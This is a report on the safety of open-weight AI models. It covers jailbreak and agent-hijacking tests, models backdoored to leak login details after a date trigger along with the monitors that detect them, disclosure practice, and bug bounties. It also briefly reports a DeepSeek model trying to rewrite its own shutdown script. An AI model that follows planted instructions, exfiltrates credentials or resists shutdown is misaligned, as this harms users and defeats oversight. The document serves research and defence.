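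The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped test the repaired Fable 5, accepts this limit in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, using only prompts, and treats the results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which also tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working exploits when CAISI didn't say the purpose was malicious, so anyone could get that kind of help without a jailbreak or changes to the model.

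In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI take jailbreaks of open models more seriously. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it refused every harmful request they made directly. But a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model worked every time, without changes. They argue that because nobody can patch the released copies, people with little skill can go on reusing such a jailbreak indefinitely.

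That is true of the copies, but the FAR.AI team tested through DeepSeek's own API, where DeepSeek could block the jailbreak for everybody. A jailbreak also gives something new to people who can't run such a large model themselves. Models without safeguards are most common among small models. In 10a Labs' count, 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough for many laptops. So public jailbreaks probably matter most for the largest open models, and the companies that host those models can do something about them.

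Outsiders can also measure how much harm someone could do by misusing a released model. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only ability and cost, not safeguards. The model appeared about eight months behind the leading American models on CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, but only about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to publish.

In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI was already serving to users and planned to release as open weights within days. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts,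 and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so most real companies should be harder to attack.

A result like this is useful even to people who never use the model, although it can't change the weights. People who run small, poorly protected networks learn that strangers will soon be able to download a program that can sometimes break into such networks. These operators can install updates and tighten access whether or not Moonshot acts.

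### Attacks on products built on the model

Many companies use a model as an agent that reads emails, websites or files and then acts on a user's behalf. This exposes it to agent hijacking, which CAISI describes as planting malicious instructions in material the agent will read, to try to make the agent follow them. The attacker may be a stranger who has only sent an email and can't retrain the company's copy of the model.

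The company wants to defend itself. If it learns that its model is easy to hijack, it can limit what the agent may do, require a person to approve payments, add a filter or switch models. None of these steps needs a patch from the original developer, so a finding can be valuable months after release.

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack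 Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so the results should also apply to a company that downloads the model and adds no protection.

CAISI isn't neutral. The White House had told it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary announced the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". But its later results are more favorable to a Chinese developer. No publicly available attack hijacked GLM-5.2, even though CAISI chose the best of 31 for each situation it tested. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks, and GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open models did, though not as long as closed American ones. That search covered only one type of attack, so more testing could change the ranking. Still, a company choosing an open model for an email agent in the summer of 2026 had a good reason to prefer GLM-5.2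 to an old DeepSeek model.

Switching models will not solve the problem completely. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed developers' reported figures for major models up to July 2025. Attackers with ten tries could still get a planted or manipulative instruction past the model about half the time. Newer models may do better, but a company would be unwise to rely on the model alone to protect a bank account that its agent can access.

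A product's own users can attack it too. A shop's customer may try to jailbreak its chatbot into saying something dangerous or embarrassing, and since the shop has the weights and the customer doesn't, the jailbreak is worth knowing about. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Chang, Conley and colleagues at Cisco tested how well eight open models resist such attempts. The models came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The researchers sent each model 1,024 single prompts. They also had an AI system try to steer each model towards a forbidden answer over longer conversations, and another AI system judged the results.

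Single-prompt attacks succeeded 13% of the time on average, and attacks over longer conversations succeeded 64% of the time. The success rate rose from 6% to 40% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and from 22% to 93% for Mistral Large-2. A company that tests its chatbot only with single questions could therefore think it much safer than it is. Once it knows this, it can test longer conversations and add a filter that checks the whole conversation.

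Cisco has a commercial interest in these results. It ran the tests with its own security product and recommends in the study that companies buy professional protection. It also rounds the increase up to twofold to tenfold, when its own figures for the eight models range from 1.7 to 8.5 times. Chang and colleagues warn that the AI judge may have made mistakes in both directions. I would not put much weight on the exact percentages, but the increase is large and appears in all eight models.

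The ranking of the models is less convincing. Google's Gemma 3 did best in long conversations, at 26%, and Chang and colleagues suggest that this reflects Google's emphasis on safety. But they tested a version with only one billion weights, far fewer than any of the others. A model that small may have resisted the attacks just because it is bad at following long conversations.

Findings about an original model can also help companies that use a modified version. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that jailbreaks worked much better on a fine-tuned model if they were developed on the model it was tuned from than if they were developed on an unrelated one. A company that has fine-tuned Llama should therefore test its own version when someone reports a weakness in Llama.

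### Faults that hurt honest users

A model can also do harm when nobody is attacking it, for instance by giving bad advice, stating falsehoods or treating some groups worse than others. Its users have good reason to act on a warning about such flaws.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a good example of a fault found ten months after release. CrowdStrike, a security company, downloaded the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and gave the model 50 programming tasks. It repeated each task with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as a bank or an organisation run by Uyghurs, none of which were relevant to the programming. It ran every combination five times, making 30,250 prompts for each model, and used an AI judge to look for security flaws. The judge had identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 answers that a person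 checked.

When CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for code without saying what it was for, 19% of the code was vulnerable. Lawfare reports 16% for a Western open model, so DeepSeek-R1 was competitive on ordinary tasks. When CrowdStrike said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning the whole program.

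The Tibet figure comes from only 250 answers, of which 68 were vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. With 121 descriptions, a few would look bad by chance. The overall pattern is harder to dismiss, because the descriptions that did worst were about topics the Chinese government considers sensitive. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek intended this. It suggests that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this also affected the code it wrote.

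A company that reads this study can review the code the model writes, remove irrelevant details from its prompts, or use another model. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it, since general benchmarks are not enough. An ordinary programming test would have missed this fault because its prompts would not have mentioned Tibet.

The warning may not reach everyone who needs it. DeepSeek also released smaller models trained on R1's answers, and the one CrowdStrike tested often showed the same bias more strongly. A programmer who uses a small model on a laptop may not realise that a report about R1, which has 671 billion weights, also applies to the smaller one.

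Some faults are much more common in one language than in another. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% when asked in English. A school choosing a model for teaching Chinese would learn very little from an English test, but the Chinese result could lead it to pick a different model.

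### Behaviour planted in training

An attacker could fine-tune an open model to misbehave under certain conditions and then upload it. Casper and colleagues consider open models more exposed to this because many people may handle each one. The attacker may not need to do the training. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data made a model misbehave in response to particular prompts.

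In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built such models to see whether users would notice. They fine-tuned two small Qwen models to work as programming agents that behaved normally until the computer's date reached a chosen year. After that, the agents did what the user asked but also sent the user's login details to an outsider. They did so in at least 99.6% of requests, and in the main tests their replies never mentioned it. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the problem, as the larger model scored about as well as the original across 18 of them, including some that test safety.

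Users who approve an agent's actions for the first week and then stop checking would probably miss this. Three of the four detection methods tested worked. Anyone who runs an agent can use a monitor that checks each action before it happens. Someone with the weights can run the model at unusually random settings and look for suspicious actions. A hosting site or safety team can train a clean model in the same way as the suspect one and compare the weights. The fourth method, comparing scores on alignment benchmarks, which are tests of how well a model behaves, failed.

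The monitor caught every malicious action and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. An agent that takes a hundred legitimate actions a day would cause about two false alarms a day, which most companies could tolerate. But all the malicious actions were identical apart from the conversation around them, so catching them all doesn't show that the monitor would detect a different kind of theft.

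Other researchers look for the planted behaviour in the model itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It could do worse if the trigger varies or if the attacker has trained the model to hide it. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases very similar to the trigger in one test model, but none of them set off the planted behaviour.

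Even a partial result like that could be enough. A company deciding whether to install the model needs only a good reason for suspicion, although a developer trying to repair it might need the exact trigger. Honest users have no reason to keep a model that steals passwords, whereas many wanted to keep Stable Diffusion 1.5 despite its faults. A clear public warning should therefore have a high reach, at least among people who hear it and recognise the model they have. The attacker can upload the same weights under another name, so it helps if the warning includes a way to identify the file.

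A late discovery can't undo what the model has already done. A company that learns its agent has been leaking passwords for six months can change the passwords, but it can't get back any documents already stolen with them. Nobody knows how common such models are. Pallakonda and colleagues built their own, so their work shows that the attack is possible and hard to notice, but doesn't measure how often anyone tries it.

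### What community jailbreak discovery can and cannot do

Hobbyists and independent researchers jailbreak open models and post the results, often unasked and unpaid. This does little to reduce private misuse, for the reasons above, but other people can use their findings.

A company with a public chatbot can use each posted jailbreak to test its own product, add a filter if the jailbreak works, and test again after the next update. Government testers also reuse published attacks, as CAISI did when it tested GLM-5.2 partly with public jailbreaks and hijacking attacks. But publishing a jailbreak may help some attackers, especially those who use hosted models.

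The developer can use the same material when it trains its next model. DeepSeek apparently did not, or tried and failed, since the old jailbreak that Struppek and colleagues used on V4-Pro had already been posted on social media. Testing for it would have taken DeepSeek very little time. GLM-5.2 did much better against public jailbreaks. Z.ai may have trained the model to resist them, in which case the people who posted them helped make it safer. But CAISI doesn't explain the difference, and Z.ai published no results on safeguards.

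DeepSeek may now be paying more attention to outside findings. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy requiring separate approval before it releases a model's weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), it will also test such models without the filters it uses on its own servers. About a week earlier, the evaluation group Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without filters and 12% with them.

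The evaluation probably didn't cause the policy. A week is not long to write and approve a 12-page policy, so DeepSeek had probably started earlier. Concordia AI may have had more influence by helping to write a list of unacceptable risks, which the policy also draws on. We will only find out whether any of this makes a difference when DeepSeek releases its next model.

Outside findings also matter because many developers publish little about their safety testing. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had a published safety result that matched the specific model, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The companies may have done more testing in private, but someone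 choosing among these models often has to rely on outsiders' findings or test the models themselves.

A posted jailbreak is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is, because the person who posts it may show one alarming answer without checking whether it is correct or how often the method works. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show that a jailbreak can get past a refusal but lower the quality of the answer. Struppek and colleagues measured V4-Pro's abilities after jailbreaking it and found that it kept nearly all its skill in biology, chemistry and programming. That finding is much more worrying than a single alarming answer.

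Volunteers also choose what to test, and they are likely to spend most of their time on famous new models and very little on the thousands of modified versions that companies may be using. If nobody has posted a jailbreak for one of these versions, that may be because nobody has tried to find one.

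## How does coordinated disclosure work when no patch will follow?

A tester who finds a flaw in an open model has to decide whom to tell, how long to wait before publishing, and how much detail to give. Software security has had answers to these questions for decades, but those answers depend on someone writing a patch and users installing it.

### The ordinary process and the reason for silence

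Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled reports of software vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes how a case normally runs. Someone finds a vulnerability and reports it privately to the vendor, the company responsible for the software. The vendor checks the report, decides how urgent it is, and writes and tests a patch. The vendor and the finder then publish an advisory, and users install the patch. If the vendor doesn't answer, or if the vulnerability affects several vendors, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in.

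Security researchers call the silence between the report and the advisory an embargo. It is meant to protect users until they can install a patch. If the finder published on the first day, attackers could start exploiting the flaw immediately, while most users could do little except stop using the program. Once a patch exists, the benefit of telling users about it usually outweighs the help the advisory gives attackers.

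The finder normally also sets a deadline, because a vendor that could count on silence might never fix the flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives an example from a hosted model. Google researchers found they could make ChatGPT repeat parts of its training data. They told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days, a standard period in software.

Software embargoes often end before a patch is ready, but users can usually expect one eventually. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites a study of 1,396 vulnerability reports on Python packages, in which developers fixed about 41% of the vulnerabilities only after they had become public. The median delay from report to fix was two months, compared with 11 days in a smaller study of JavaScript packages.

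### What public weights do to each step

Reporting a flaw privately to the developer first still makes sense, because the developer can use the report to improve its next version and any copy it hosts. But telling only the developer leaves most of the work of disclosure undone.

Checking a report is easier with an open model. Cattell and colleagues point out that a hosted model can change without its users knowing, and that nobody outside the company can reproduce a problem after the company has fixed it. Published weights stay the same, so anyone can repeat the test years later, and the developer will find it harder to deny the flaw.

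An embargo has no natural end when a patch will never reach every copy of the model. Keeping the flaw secret also protects people less, because anyone can search for it on a private computer. An API operator might see in its records that a second person had found the technique, and could warn the first finder that it was no longer secret, but nobody would notice a second discovery made with downloaded weights.

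An advisory for ordinary software mainly tells people to install the patch, but an advisory for an open model has to tell deployers what they can do without the developer, which may mean switching to another model. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes the controversy in 2004 when CERT/CC advised people to use a different browser, and says it would be harder still to tell them to use a different phone or bank. Switching models is probably closer to switching browsers for a company that uses an open model as released, though a company that has fine-tuned one would lose more by switching.

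The finder also has to reach these deployers. In the ordinary process, CERT/CC treats direct contact by the finder or the coordinator as an optional addition to the route through the vendor. For an open model, direct contact should be the main route, but nobody has a list of deployers to contact.

CERT/CC has faced a more extreme version of this problem. It published a warning that an attacker can fool any classifier (a model that sorts things into categories) trained with gradient descent, a very common method. The method's inventors could not repair other people's products, and CERT/CC could not tell which products used it. An open model at least has a developer to contact, but there is still no list of affected products.

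### What counts as a flaw, and who decides

Software vendors and researchers mostly agree that a vulnerability is a weakness that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. A model that treats one group of people worse than another may have no such weakness, so Cattell and colleagues proposed a separate process for flaws, which they define as unexpected behaviour outside the developer's stated intent and scope for the model.

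One bad answer is rarely enough to show a flaw, because people expect models to make mistakes. A spam filter can work normally and still let through an unwanted email, so a report is much more useful if it shows an easy way to get any email past the filter. In one disclosure process, the person who finds a flaw submits examples of the behaviour and argues that it contradicts the model card. The developer can accept the report, ask for more data or reject it. The finder can then appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data that the developer doesn't want the finder to see.

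This process suits a developer that makes detailed promises. Cattell and colleagues contrast two open models from 2023. Meta's Llama 2 had a long model card, while Mistral's first model had a sparse one because Mistral meant it as a base for other people's systems. The researchers accept that such a purpose rules out many reports. A developer of open weights could therefore avoid most complaints by promising very little. As a partial answer, they propose extending the model card to uses that have become common, even if the developer never planned for them.

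The disclosure proposal otherwise barely addresses open weights. The finder's report goes to the developer, who is supposed to begin a repair if the panel upholds it. For copies already downloaded, the panel's ruling itself may be the most useful result, since it gives deployers a reason to believe the finder when the developer disagrees. A trial at DEF CON in 2024 tested the process on a real model.

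### Who would receive the report

A flaw in one model often exists in others, so the finder may have to tell many organisations. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* summarises a 2025 paper by 34 authors that proposes two ways to make this easier. The first is a standard report that describes the system, the flaw, how to reproduce it, how often it occurs and which policies it breaks. The second is a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass the report on to everyone who could act on it and decide how long to delay publication.

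Its list of recipients fits open models unusually well. It includes developers, sites that distribute models, companies that host them, app makers, suppliers of training data and government agencies. Longpre and Appel don't discuss open weights separately, and they admit that it's hard to know whom to tell when companies build models into products without saying so. But a centre of this kind could warn a company that hosts DeepSeek's model even if DeepSeek ignored the report.

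Some of the same people have since built part of it. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 ways to report AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Four of the 12 belong to Anthropic, Google or OpenAI and take reports only about that company's own products. Only three allow anonymous reports, and eight have arrangements to share reports with other organisations. The researchers found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

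FLARE-AI is an online form with up to 30 fields, six of them required. It produces one machine-readable report, and the finder chooses who gets it. The intended recipients include CERT/CC, the security organisation MITRE, Hugging Face, several developers and public databases of AI failures. The system does not store the reports, so it holds no collection of unrepaired flaws for attackers to steal.

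For an open model, Hugging Face may be the most valuable name on that list, because it could put a warning on the model's page and contact people who have uploaded modified versions. FLARE-AI does not yet trace those versions. Longpre and colleagues leave the study of flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work, and they do not treat open-weight models separately.

The delivery system was also unfinished at its launch, when the demo delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, July 2026). The developers consulted were Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, but Chinese companies make most of the leading open models. A form that works well for reporting a flaw in Claude may be of little use to someone who finds one in Kimi or GLM, unless Moonshot AI and Z.ai agree to take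 part.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house for jailbreak reports. It would judge how serious each jailbreak is, inform the developers and the relevant government bodies, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a reward funded by the developers, and release figures on how long each model took to fix.

They write throughout as if the developer can fix the model, and never mention open weights. They also don't name companies that host other people's models as recipients. Adding these companies would be simple, but the figures would need more thought, since there might be no date when an open model could be called fixed. The clearing house could instead report how many of the main hosting companies had blocked the jailbreak after 30 or 90 days.

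### Legal protection for testers

A person who tests a hosted model may break the company's terms by trying to get harmful answers. Terms that forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection can rule out ordinary research methods. Longpre and Appel want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise to take no legal action against researchers who follow published rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that existing promises may not cover jailbreaks, which many companies exclude from their security programmes.

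Someone who tests downloaded weights depends less on the developer's goodwill but may still worry about the licence, especially if it forbids harmful uses and doesn't say whether a test counts as one. A safe harbour from the developer would help ease that worry.

In many places it is illegal to possess sexual images of children for any reason, so a tester who makes an image generator produce one may commit a crime by proving the flaw. Sending the image to the developer could be a second crime. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined, only the AI Incident Database's gave guidance on such cases. FLARE-AI blocks these reports and directs people to the authorities. The law may therefore discourage people from testing open image generators for one of their worst known harms.

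### When does publication help defenders?

Many security specialists think that publishing weaknesses makes people safer in the long run, even if it helps some attackers at first. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against assuming this holds for AI. They were writing about research papers, but their reasoning also applies to flaws in released models.

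One way to decide whether to publish a flaw is to ask whether attackers would have learned of it anyway, whether defenders can use the information to build an effective protection, and how much it costs to spread that protection. Software does well on the last two points because a good patch can close a hole completely and costs almost nothing to copy. A weakness in master-key locks is harder to fix because owners may have to replace the locks. Whether to publish a flaw in an open model likewise depends on what the people at risk can do about it.

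Faults that hurt honest users are the easiest to disclose. When CrowdStrike reported that mentioning Tibet in a prompt made DeepSeek-R1's code less secure, attackers gained at most a hint about whose programs to examine. An embargo would only have left programmers using the model for longer without knowing about the fault.

Attacks on products need more care. Thieves can use a working method for hijacking an email agent the day it appears, while a company may need weeks to build and test a filter. A short embargo makes sense, followed by publication with advice on defending against the attack. The same goes for a jailbreak that works on public chatbots.

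If someone has planted harmful behaviour in a model, users should hear immediately which file to avoid. But the finder has good reason to withhold the phrase that triggers the behaviour, because anyone who learned it could use it against people who missed the warning.

Misuse by people who hold the weights is the hardest case. Another jailbreak hardly matters to them. But suppose a tester finds a way to get an open model to give correct help with a step in making a biological weapon that other models get wrong. No filter could stop people with private copies from using the method, and almost no ordinary deployer could do anything useful with it. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, the method should stay secret, with no release date.

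The finder could still warn governments, or companies that make DNA to order, which could watch for suspicious requests. It is less clear what to tell the public. If the finder names the model, people who want to misuse it learn which one to download, but if everyone stays silent, the developer may release a more capable version with the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose eventually letting researchers describe their work in general terms while keeping harmful answers and full prompts private. That seems a reasonable compromise for open models too, as long as the description doesn't make the method easy to rediscover.

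### The chip that nobody could update

In 2008, researchers at Radboud University Nijmegen in the Netherlands faced a similar choice after they broke the security of the Mifare Classic, a chip in contactless cards (*Security Flaw in Mifare Classic*, 2008). The manufacturer, NXP, had sold about a billion of them. Passengers used the cards on public transport in London and Hong Kong, and employees used them to open office doors. SecureIDNews (2008) reported that the chip was in 2 million Dutch building passes.

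The researchers showed that they could copy an employee's card by bumping into that person with a portable reader. The card encrypted data in hardware and was not programmable, so NXP could not send out an update. The university knew of no technical countermeasure.

The university informed the Dutch government on Friday 7 March, NXP on Sunday and the developer of the Dutch transport card on Monday. On Wednesday the minister told parliament about the flaw, and the university announced it publicly but withheld the details. The university advised organisations to strengthen their other security checks, which they could do without waiting for new cards. The government said it would do so in its own buildings.

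The researchers planned to publish the full method in October. In July NXP asked a court to stop them. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the company argued that publication would make attacks much easier and that some customers would need years to change their systems. The judge allowed publication and, according to Radboud University Nijmegen (2008), found that the university had acted with due care. In *Why Being Open about Security Makes Us All Safer in the Long Run*, Schneier (2008) quotes and agrees with the court's view that any damage to NXP came from selling a chip with shortcomings.

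NXP was right that seven months was not enough for every customer to replace its cards. But secrecy was unlikely to last for years, since two German researchers had already announced in December 2007 that they had worked out the chip's secret algorithm. The university released its warning separately from the method, so organisations could start protecting themselves within a week, long before would-be thieves got the university's instructions.

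The case also shows what defenders can do when the attacker owns the faulty object. A dishonest passenger could alter a card at home, but still had to present it to a reader that the transport company controlled, and NXP said there were ways to detect tampered cards. A fraudster with an open model likewise has to get a message past an email provider or a bank. These organisations can use a warning even though they don't control the model. There may be no equivalent checkpoint if the misuse happens entirely on a private computer, as when someone makes illegal images for personal use.

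### What an embargo could still buy

Hosting companies are most likely to use the time before publication. *Whisper Leak* (2025) gives some idea of how much they need. It describes a weakness that let someone watching encrypted internet traffic guess what a user was discussing with a chatbot. The researchers told 28 providers of language models in June 2025 and published in November.

OpenAI and xAI had dealt with the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied despite repeated messages. The weakness was in how providers sent the answers, so these fixes did not test whether weights can be repaired. But Microsoft's fix covered models hosted on its Azure cloud service, which shows that a hosting company can protect its customers without the developer changing a model.

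An embargo of a few weeks would have ended before any of those four fixes, while one of several years would have protected only the providers that were ignoring the problem. A few months with a fixed end date therefore seems sensible for a flaw that hosts can block. The right period will depend on how hard it is to build a filter and how soon somebody else might find the flaw.

Large deployers could use the same period to add filters or restrict their agents. The finder can't tell every deployer, because each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, so small companies would be the last to know. An early public warning without details, like the one in the Mifare case, would be fairer to them. But it is riskier with an open model, since attackers can run thousands of automated tests on their own copies to find the flaw. If a flaw looks easy to rediscover, it may be better to warn the main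 hosts first and tell everyone else as soon as those hosts have a filter.

An embargo may do even more good for people who use closed models. If a jailbreak developed on open weights also works on Claude or ChatGPT, an embargo gives Anthropic and OpenAI time to block it for all their users before it becomes public. A tester should therefore try the technique on the leading hosted models, where their terms allow it, before deciding whom to tell.

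The order of the reports matters too, because someone who takes a weapons-related jailbreak to a paid programme first might then be unable to warn the companies that host the open model on which it also works. The confidentiality agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons bounties cover everything a researcher submits, and Anthropic's applies even to jailbreaks it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether participants may tell other affected developers. Anthropic's newer channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 explicitly lets them do so.

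## What have bug bounties on open models produced?

The Allen Institute for AI ran a bug bounty on its open model OLMo in 2024, and OpenAI ran a much larger contest on gpt-oss-20b in 2025. The two programmes' prizes totalled just over half a million dollars. Neither appears to have led its developer to revise weights that people had already downloaded, but they produced a corrected model card, many public write-ups and at least one finding that also applies to OpenAI's closed models.

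### OLMo at DEF CON, August 2024

The organisers of the DEF CON event wanted to try out the disclosure process that Cattell and colleagues had proposed. OLMo ran alongside WildGuard, a separate model from the same institute that screens for harmful requests and answers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers jokingly told a packed room that the hackers would find no flaws. The organisers had deliberately filled the model card with claims that no language model could meet.

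Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports. A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged them on site by asking whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card. The panel paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

Most reports failed the first check. In ordinary software, one working exploit proves that a vulnerability exists, so many hackers submitted a single prompt that had produced a harmful answer. The panel wanted evidence of a systematic failure. For example, the organisers claimed in the model card that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One toxic answer is consistent with that claim, so a hacker could refute it only by showing that the model failed more than 5% of the time.

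During the first day, the panel introduced two prize levels, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. The small prizes kept people interested, but they also made it worthwhile to mass-produce jailbreaks. At the end of the day the panel stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, so people submitting them had to show a more general failure and compete for $500.

One security engineer was annoyed when the panel rejected his single prompts and again when it changed the rules. He kept talking to the panel, learned to collect better evidence, and earned $2,350, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues think he needed both the early $50 prizes and the later, higher standard to persist.

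The decision to stop paying for single jailbreaks suits open models particularly well, because people who have the weights don't need jailbreaks. A measured failure rate is more useful than a single jailbreak to a company deciding how much to trust the model or its filter.

The prize for the best single report went to a finding that didn't need a jailbreak. In *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by Georgetown University's security and technology research centre, CSET, the winner recalls noticing that OLMo's model card did not mention legal advice. The winner asked the model about laws that don't exist. When asked to summarise an invented Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", OLMo supplied a bill number and described the contents.

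The winner first submitted eight such prompts, and the panel asked for 20. The finished report showed that OLMo would give legal advice, misstate the law and invent legal documents. The organisers then changed the model card to rule out legal advice as a use.

McGregor and colleagues think this edit makes responsible users much less likely to repeat two earlier incidents in which lawyers gave courts invented cases. That seems optimistic. The lawyers had used ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which are finished products, and a lawyer using a product built on OLMo would probably never see OLMo's model card. The edit is more likely to help a company choosing a model for a legal product.

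The change was also smaller than it sounds, because the Allen Institute had already ruled out legal advice in another document, which the participants did not have. The organisers had deliberately overclaimed in the model card, so some of the "flaws" were failures to meet claims that nobody expected OLMo to meet.

The reports also led the panel to a fault in the event's software. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the software sent it back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, instead of issuing a refusal itself. This left the system easier to jailbreak than the panel had expected. A company with the same setup can fix the fault in its own software without changing the model's weights.

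The hackers found some jailbreaks that the institute had not known about. McGregor and colleagues expected the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit, but no one seems to have publicly traced a change in a later version to a particular report.

### OpenAI's contest on gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI opened its contest on 5 August 2025, the day it published the weights. Outside experts had reviewed some of its safety tests before the release, but entrants got the model at the same time as everyone else. They had three weeks to submit up to five findings each, and OpenAI offered ten prizes of $50,000.

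The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. An entrant's copy of Kaggle's page, *Red-Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), lists 5,555 entrants and 207 submissions, but it apparently dates from before the deadline. *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from the Munich machine-learning research centre MCML, gives later figures of over 5,900 participants and more than 600 submissions. Some entrants worked in teams, but most people who signed up seem never to have submitted anything.

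The seven judges included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. They looked for problems such as deception, sabotage, leaked data and models that behave better when they detect a test. They scored each finding from 0 to 10 for severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and what it added to red-teaming methods. An exact duplicate of a known problem got zero for novelty. The judges gave no separate score for showing how to repair or block a problem.

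Entrants could use any method that did not retrain the model or alter its weights. This excluded fine-tuning, the obvious method for someone who wants to misuse a private copy. OpenAI had tried malicious fine-tuning itself before the release, so it may have seen less need to pay others to do it. Because of the rule, the contest mainly tested how the model behaves as published, which matters most to honest users and to companies that build products on it.

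One winning team came from University College London and Holistic AI, a company that sells software for overseeing AI systems. The team found weaknesses that appear only when gpt-oss-20b works as an agent that uses tools and memory and hands on tasks. Holistic AI (2025) reports that one kind of attack succeeded 67% of the time against the agent and never against the model alone.

The size of that gap should be treated with caution. *Mind the Gap* (2025), the research version, reports tests only at the model's lowest reasoning setting. The attacks on the agent also went through more rounds of improvement than the attacks on the model alone, which may account for part of the difference. The practical advice to test the whole agent is still sound for a company that plans to use the model as one.

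Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui found a weakness in how the model identifies where a piece of text came from. Their entry was among the prize-winners and honourable mentions at the closing workshop. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, Durner names it as a favourite, partly because the weakness also affected o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models.

Their follow-up, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), extends the result to GPT-5. The tested models complied with harmful requests at most 4% of the time when the requests were made plainly or with standard jailbreaks. The new attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against o4-mini and both gpt-oss models, and between 17% and 52% against three sizes of GPT-5. OpenAI can use this finding to protect users of its hosted models.

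Having the weights helped Ye and colleagues explain the weakness as well as find it. They measured activity inside an open model before it answered, and used this to rank 626 attempts by how confused the model seemed about the source of the text. The attack worked in 9% of the attempts in the group where the model seemed least confused and 90% in the group where it seemed most confused.

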